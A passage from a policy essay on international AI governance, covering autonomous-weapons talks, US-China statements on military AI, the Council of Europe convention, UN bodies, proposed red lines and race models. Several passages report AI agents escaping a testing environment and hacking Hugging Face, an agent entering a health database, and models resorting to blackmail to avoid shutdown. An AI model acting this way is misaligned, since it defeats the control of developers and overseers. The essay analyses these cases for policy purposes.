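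Statements of support are also weak evidence when another country is certain to block a treaty. Ukraine is developing more autonomous drones, and it too was open to a protocol, according to RBC-Ukraine. It may sincerely want one that binds Russia, but as long as Russia refused to agree, Ukraine could say so without risking limits on its own drones. The same may be true of China.

### What a later treaty could use

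Defenders of the talks can reply that states need common definitions before they can sign a treaty. The American delegate said in September that agreement on a definition had "long eluded us". A future treaty could also adopt the two tiers, which many states had wanted from the start. Before the final session, the Red Cross judged the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026).

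The growth in support for the draft is better evidence for this defence than the text is. By November 2025, 46 countries had said that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin, according to Stop Killer Robots. By the following August, the number had passed 70, including 66 CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). A concrete draft gave governments something to endorse, but they endorsed it before the September deletions, so a later treaty might do better to start from the older version.

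Some campaigners want to repeat the landmine strategy for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued for moving to another forum after nearly ten years without tangible results. Diplomats had already objected that a ban would be of little use if it bound dozens of countries that made no such weapons, A News reported in 2021. In September 2026, Singapore also said that a binding treaty without the most capable states would hardly be effective.

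The objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. A country that cleared its own minefields saved lives whatever the United States did, but a country that renounces autonomous weapons remains exposed to those of its enemies and may lose a capability it expects to need. However, the objection depends on only a few states mattering, and this is becoming less true. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told KIOS that individuals and armed groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. A ban among willing states could restrict production and sales in many countries that might otherwise supply such weapons.

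In September, Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and any other forum counterproductive. India and South Africa also warned against separate talks, although South Africa, unlike Russia, wants negotiations. A forum where it has a veto is convenient for a state that opposes new rules, but a state that wants them has reason to stay only if the military powers might eventually agree.

Article 8 of the convention offers a route between staying and leaving. A majority of members can convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. The 66 members that said they were ready to negotiate are just over half of the 128, but some of them might hesitate to force a conference on the United States and Russia. The article also does not specify how the conference would vote, so opponents could demand consensus there too.

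## What states have agreed on AI so far

The autonomous weapons talks cover only one use of AI. Governments have made several other commitments, including joint statements by leaders, a treaty, and agreements to hold meetings. None yet both sets a specific limit and gives other states a way to check compliance.

### Human control of military decisions

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so.

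The statement probably did not change either government's plans. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022, and the Chinese leadership keeps tight control of its nuclear forces for its own reasons. The statement has no legal force, and neither side can inspect the other's command system, so a breach might go unnoticed until it was too late to respond.

The statement also covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret signs of an incoming attack and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve the recommendation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised this wider problem at the Security Council on 24 November 2026, calling the integration of AI into nuclear command and communication systems a recipe for catastrophe (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for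 AI*, 2026).

The depth of the promise could change without anyone rewriting it. If faster missiles left leaders less time to respond, governments would be more tempted to automate the decision, so the same promise would restrain them more.

Donald Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Chinese state media attribute a vaguer remark to Xi. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military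 Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Even Bessent's version requires very little, because people already decide whether to launch major operations. A general who orders an attack has met the condition, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they have not agreed on which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

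### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty intended to be legally binding. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations.

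The convention requires its parties to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess and reduce risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. For other companies, a government can apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures", which leaves it much freedom.

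The convention has three large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment at the American company OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The research exemption matters in such cases because lawyers could argue about whether the convention would have covered the test.

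The convention comes close to addressing red lines in one provision, which requires each party to assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. But each party decides which uses those are, and a government that considers a ban and rejects it has still complied.

Parties to the convention report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that, and each must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The convention has no fines or trade measures. Parties that disagree about what it means are supposed to negotiate. Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

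The convention is deeper for some countries than for others. The European Union already has a stricter law, the AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses and punishes violations with fines. A government with no AI law might have to do much more to comply. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and none did in the first year. A state that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but does not have to carry out its duties. The United States looks unlikely to ratify under Trump, whom VOA quotes as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

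### The United Nations

Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the most widely accepted principles on AI come from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. Its members adopted them in 2021 as a non-binding recommendation. The principles come close to setting red lines by stating that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour.

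China accepted the recommendation but has continued to use AI to watch its population. Members report on their own progress and face no penalty for ignoring the principles. Like the 1954 limits on oil discharges from tankers, the ban on mass surveillance is strict as written but has had little visible effect on the states it would restrict most.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and publishes an annual report that can inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military uses, and neither can set binding limits on what governments or companies do.

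They resemble the research and meetings that governments agreed to in the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The panel can at least give governments a shared account of events. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts that the panel published a description of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. But the panel has no power to make companies hand over information.

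AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Dwan sees more agreement on safety than there was during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the dialogue. At that time, developing countries suspected that rich ones were using safety as a reason to deny them the technology, and some asked whether the result would be another nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

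The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagree about what the United Nations should do about AI. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Security Council can impose duties on every state, but the United States can veto them.

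### The American and Chinese incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

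The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way, according to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Agents have already entered government systems in other countries. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a health statistics database.

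The two governments have agreed to create a channel but have not yet said what they must report through it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. He says the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

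Neither government gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so warning each other is closer to a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma. But a warning may reveal how capable a company's unreleased system is, or how poorly the company guards it. A government might prefer to keep quiet if it thought the other would never trace the incident. A duty to report promptly would therefore require much more than a telephone line, and would probably be the deepest commitment the two countries have made on AI.

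On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The September statements promised another exchange by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round that month, and that the two governments had set the next for 27 November. It is not clear whether that round went ahead or what it produced.

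The presidents met in Shenzhen eight days before that date. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

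Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He believes the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

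### What campaigners and UN officials want

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urges governments to go much further and agree on red lines that are clear, verifiable and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The same thresholds would apply to all companies that provide advanced AI. The organisers' examples include bans on giving AI control over nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without permission.

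None of the agreements described here meets that standard, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The statement on nuclear weapons comes closest in content, but it has no means of verification or enforcement. The accord that American technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is no substitute, because it is voluntary and domestic and places no duty on any state.

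Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar appeal on 7 September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he addressed it to the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains. This group is much smaller than the whole United Nations and would include the countries that make advanced chips.

Türk said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI's agents had escaped two months earlier, and more than one company has published tests in which its models resorted to something like blackmail. A red line against such behaviour would be far deeper than the promise about nuclear weapons, because companies would have to change how they build or test their systems to comply.

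Guterres made the most recent request on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the United Nations and Barbados held in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking them only to "begin discussions" on one. Even a framework developed within a year would arrive almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so it would also arrive under a new Secretary-General.

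The proposed framework may also contain no red lines. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the summit's organisers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the work should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared ways of evaluating and verifying their risks. If governments agreed on those, they would have some of the tools needed to check compliance with a later prohibition.

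Many countries could not yet use such tools. A UN official at the summit said high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

One proposal made in Bridgetown does involve a penalty. In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, dpa-AFX reports. This is only a suggestion so far, but if governments with large markets adopted it, companies that stayed out would lose sales, much as countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade.

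The table compares the commitments that governments have already made.

| Commitment | Likely depth | How others can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | High on paper for states that practise mass surveillance, little in practice | Governments report on themselves | Criticism |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Close to zero at present | No procedure | Distrust, if the other side finds out |
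| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Low in the EU, possibly higher elsewhere after ratification | Reports to other parties and oversight bodies at home | Criticism, and any penalties in national law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | No limits on AI | Nothing to check | None |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Low until the two sides agree on what to report | No procedure announced | The other side may stop sharing warnings |
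| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Close to zero as Bessent describes it | No procedure announced | None announced |

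## Whether modest AI red lines would deepen

A first agreement on AI could combine a specific prohibition with a way to check compliance. Campaigners and scientists have proposed many prohibitions, and the four in the table differ in ways that affect whether they could lead to a deeper agreement.

| Red line | Gain from crossing it alone | Can others detect a crossing? | Cost of keeping it | Closest game |
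|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Very little at present | Hardly at all | Almost none | Neither, since each state prefers restraint anyway |
| AI help with weapons of mass destruction | Small for public systems, larger for secret military ones | Partly for public systems, hardly for secret ones | Moderate | Assurance game for public systems, prisoner's dilemma for secret ones |
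| Uncontrolled self-replication | Little, apart from savings on security | Often, once copies act on other people's computers | Low or high, depending on the wording | Close to an assurance game |
| AI that improves itself without human authorisation | Possibly a decisive lead | Poorly | High if the authorisation is real | Disputed |

### Nuclear launch and help with weapons

A president who let an AI system decide when to launch nuclear weapons would save a few minutes and risk starting a war because of a faulty sensor. That is a bad trade whatever other governments do, so a government can keep to a red line against it without trusting its rivals or sacrificing anything. Rivals also learn nothing about a government's intentions when it keeps to this line, because aggressive and peaceful leaders alike want to make the launch decision themselves.

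If fear of a first strike made the bargain more attractive, each side might automate because it suspected the other of doing so. Keeping to the red line would then be an assurance game. Inspection would be valuable but very difficult, because command software could be changed after an inspection without the inspector knowing.

AI help with weapons of mass destruction raises different problems for public and secret systems. A government whose companies sell a system that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen endangers its own population, so it has a reason to stop the sales even if no other government acts. But it achieves less if a company abroad releases a similar model for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. As in the Beijing experiment, one participant who doesn't do their part can waste the others' efforts. Strict safeguards also drive away some legitimate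 biologists, so a government may require them only if it expects other governments to do the same.

By contrast, a state that secretly wants biological weapons gains by using AI to design them while others abstain, and outsiders cannot test a model on a military server. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

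A first agreement could start with publicly available AI systems, which outsiders can at least test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far deeper treaty, but also suggests that the United States begin now by working with China on standards for testing models for weapons risks and for releasing downloadable models. Both countries would give something up by following such standards, because their companies compete for users, so compliance would reveal more about their willingness to cooperate than a promise about nuclear launch does.

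### Systems that copy or improve themselves

No government gains when an AI system copies itself across other people's computers and nobody can stop it. A state might want software that spreads through an enemy's network, but it would want to keep control of it. Most violations of a red line against uncontrolled self-copying would therefore be accidents, and companies that save time on security would make them more likely. These are the kind of violations the managerial school describes, and shared security methods might prevent more of them than threats would.

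*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, considers self-replication easier to define than most forbidden behaviour because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. It contrasts self-replication with power-seeking. An inspector enforcing a ban on power-seeking would have to decide whether a system breaks it by acquiring more computing power to finish a harmless task.

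How deep a red line on self-replication would be depends on its wording. A ban on letting a system escape mainly requires good security. A ban on systems able to copy themselves without permission, an example given by the Global Call's organisers, would be much deeper, because an agent that can rent servers and install software for a customer can probably install itself too.

The standard of proof matters just as much. The OECD article proposes that developers show before release that a system will not cross a line, and it acknowledges that the developers of many current language models probably could not do so. Even an uncontroversial line, enforced this way, could stop much of the industry. The same line would require far less of developers if governments investigated only after a system had escaped.

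The line on self-improvement could be the hardest to keep, because AI companies already use their models for research. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A company that let such systems improve their successors without waiting for people could move faster than one that waited, and its government might gain a military advantage.

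"Human authorisation" could also mean very little, since a company could comply by having a manager approve six months of automated research with one signature. A strict rule would require people to understand and approve each important change, but the longer that took, the more a company would gain by skipping it. Outsiders could estimate a data centre's electricity use or count its chips, but they could not check whether anyone had read the code.

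### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Experts disagree about which game in game theory describes a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an opposing commentator, who writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In a report for the American research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon also start from the pessimistic comparison to a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race is so dangerous that each side should prefer to stop if the other does, as in an assurance game. Another RAND publication, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create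 conditions for cooperation.

A model in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how each side could be right under different assumptions. Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C.

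Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. In the model, a state that races against a pausing rival then has about an 82 per cent chance of winning. Its average payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Comparing the payoffs this way gives three ranges.

- If C is below about 1.6, each state prefers to race even if the other pauses, although both would do better if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
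- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is an assurance game.
- If C is above about 8.9, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning would be, and nobody has measured either. The 15 per cent is also uncertain because it is based on surveys of AI researchers whose estimates vary widely.

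The model assumes that both governments assign the same value to C. If one put it at 1 and the other at 3, the first would race whatever the second did, and the second would then prefer to race too. A large lead can also undermine a pause. The leader may be willing to stop because it expects to win safely anyway, while the state behind races because it has no other chance of overtaking. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

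Keeping a promise about nuclear launch changes none of these numbers. Joint testing of advanced AI systems might change them if it persuaded both governments that losing control was more likely or more harmful than they had thought. Reassuring results would move them in the opposite direction.

### What a modest start could prepare

The *Global Call* asks governments to agree on red lines, but its text doesn't specify them. One of its organisers later said that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The organiser added that the exact wording has to be negotiated, and that even the core team was unsure about it. A critic replied that signatories may have thought they were supporting very different policies, which could cause conflict later.

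Officials could begin to settle such differences before any limit takes effect. The OECD article suggests identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The United States and China are far from doing this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into what the word means.

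Someone also has to choose which lines to define first. At a 2025 workshop described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), participants judged possible lines by their political feasibility, how clearly they could be defined, and how well crossings could be measured. These are sensible tests, but testing for political feasibility favours lines that require little of governments. The resulting list would have the same bias that Downs and colleagues found in treaties.

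A modest agreement could also give inspectors practice. Governments could use a few chips in one data centre to work on the technical problem of measuring a chip's workload without exposing the owner's secrets. Regular contact would help officials learn whom to call and whose explanations to believe. If an accident or a discovery later made governments want stricter limits, they would already have a forum to negotiate them in.

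Governments could build most of this without agreeing on any red line. A red line helps mainly by giving the work a purpose and a deadline. For example, engineers asked to check compliance with a ban on self-replication would have to decide what counts as a copy.

### Objections to modest lines

If every government would respect a red line even without an agreement, respecting it doesn't show how they would treat a more demanding one. Defenders of modest red lines can accept this and still want them, because tests and definitions are useful even to governments that distrust each other. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group is more optimistic about easy first steps. He says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the US and Chinese governments may want to "pick something relatively easy to start", which could build trust.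 But he was discussing farm trade, where both sides profit and can count the shipments. They have nothing comparable to count under the promise about nuclear launch.

Weak agreements can also use up political attention. Leaders hold few summits, and a leader who has signed a statement on AI can tell voters that the government is dealing with the problem. But this is a loss only if governments would otherwise have pursued a stronger agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own treaty does not exist, and present a staged approach as a way to act in the meantime. The Global Call's organiser counted about 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates' support for global AI rules, and thought this worthwhile even if no policy followed. Such publicity may help, but it is not evidence that any government has changed its policy.

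A ban on the worst conduct may make everything short of it look acceptable. For example, a company could present its system as safe because the system had never copied itself. Global Partners Digital (2026) argues that red lines separate harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms that no safeguard can prevent. It adds that human rights law already requires restrictions on practices that nobody can show to be necessary, proportionate and lawful. This answers the objection well for surveillance, which courts have judged for decades. It is less helpful when a company stays just short of a limit on self-improvement, because human rights law has no standard for how fast AI research may go. Requiring companies to report their work at a lower threshold would help, since they would face scrutiny before they reached the prohibition.

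### The case for a deep agreement now

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such a pair of thresholds as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict some research and move most AI chips into monitored facilities. Its members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with action to disrupt the work.

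One argument against waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspection. Delay also gives states time to spread chips more widely and build secret data centres.

These are good reasons to want a deep agreement early, but they do not make governments willing to sign one. The sequential strategy would start with willing states, but the United States and China are both indispensable and both unwilling. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

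They therefore also sketch a possible path in stages, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The two governments declare certain uses of AI off limits, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other confidentially about their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
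3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. They put the full treaty into effect.

The difficult step is from the second stage, where governments tell each other about training runs, to the third, where they stop them. Scher and colleagues expect political will to grow as leaders understand the danger better. Their stages would give both governments more information, but someone who considers the race a prisoner's dilemma would expect the governments to stay at the second stage.

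### Thirty months of AI progress

Ozone negotiators needed 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. AI could change a great deal in that time. One common measure is the length of task that a system can complete, timed by how long a skilled person would take. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months, and Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June. At four months per doubling, 30 months would bring 7.5 doublings, and

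2^7.5 ≈ 180

If AI systems could manage one-hour tasks when talks began, they would manage tasks of about 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work, by the time talks finished.

This is only an illustration, because the trend may not last and the result depends heavily on its pace. If task length doubled every seven months, as the research organisation METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the increase would be about 20-fold. METR, which devised the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A system that completes tasks 180 times as long is also not 180 times as dangerous. One commenter on *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam* points out that a system can do very well on benchmarks and still be far from posing the kind of danger that would make a useful red line.

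The ozone interval is also only one example. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without accepting a new duty. For the line on nuclear launch, missile speeds and fear of a first strike may matter more than the length of task an AI can complete. Delay matters most for the line on self-improvement, because that line would restrict faster AI research.

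Delay also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Their treaty would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continued through 30 months of negotiation, the computing needed would fall to about a sixteenth, and inspectors would have to monitor single chips to have the same assurance. This is another extrapolation, but it explains why the proposed treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

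### What could change the incentives

Cheaper verification would help in both kinds of game. In an assurance game, it removes the doubt that prevents cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, it lets a state respond before a cheater has gained much. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if early detection reduced a racer's chance of beating a pausing rival from 82 to 68 per cent, racing would stop being worthwhile once C exceeded about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Governments that disagree about the danger could then more easily agree to stop.

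Accidents could raise governments' estimates of C. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although the attack may not have been the reason. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the risk are already rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. An accident may also make a government more secretive, especially if its own companies caused it.

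Companies might come to want common rules, as DuPont did. On 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace progress and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

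These statements fit an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if its rivals did. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a company risks little by supporting common limits that its government refuses to impose. OpenAI's decision in September to pause training of its most capable models is better evidence, because the company lost time against its rivals. However, it paused after its own agents had broken out of their restrictions, so it may have been protecting itself.

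The American government has moved the other way. Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would give that reason, but so could a leader who thinks the danger is small or doubts that China would keep a bargain. Other governments might change his mind about China by accepting inspection, but that would do little to persuade him if he thinks the danger is small.

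DuPont faced regulatory pressure at home. The federal government puts no such pressure on AI companies, but New York, California and Texas have passed AI laws. If states make stricter demands, companies may have more reason to want a single national standard, and then to want foreign rivals held to it too. They might equally ask the federal government to replace the state laws with a weaker standard. DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI company that slows down has no obvious replacement to sell.

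### Designing a first agreement that can deepen

The first duty should require both sides to give something up. Advance notice of large training runs, which Scher and colleagues place in their second stage, might qualify. Companies could still train what they liked, but each government would have to reveal something about its plans, including to a rival that might exploit the information. A government that intended to race in secret would find this hard to accept. In the signalling model, though, the range of useful first steps becomes very narrow when trust is low, so negotiators might have to start by requiring notice of only the largest runs.

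Inspection should begin when the first duty takes effect, even if it covers only one data centre in each country. Otherwise a government could report nine training runs and hide a tenth. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, recommends developing tests before there is a serious risk of crossing the lines. It also proposes limiting access to global markets to countries whose regulations pass an international audit. This penalty resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and would be easier to agree on while few countries expect to suffer from it.

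Reviews need to be frequent and have fixed dates. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years but admit that the interval may have to be shorter. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double nine times in three years, an increase of about 500-fold. Their treaty would let a technical body adjust detailed thresholds more quickly, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Amendments would need consensus in the council, which protects the treaty from hasty weakening but also lets either country block stricter terms.

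Members could reverse that rule for a few steps they had agreed on in advance. For example, the threshold for reporting a training run could fall on a fixed date unless every member voted to keep the old one, as with the WTO's rule for panel reports. A government that changed its mind could still leave. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and make a departing state give up its large groups of chips. A modest first agreement could not impose those terms, but it could require enough notice for the other members to prepare for losing inspections.
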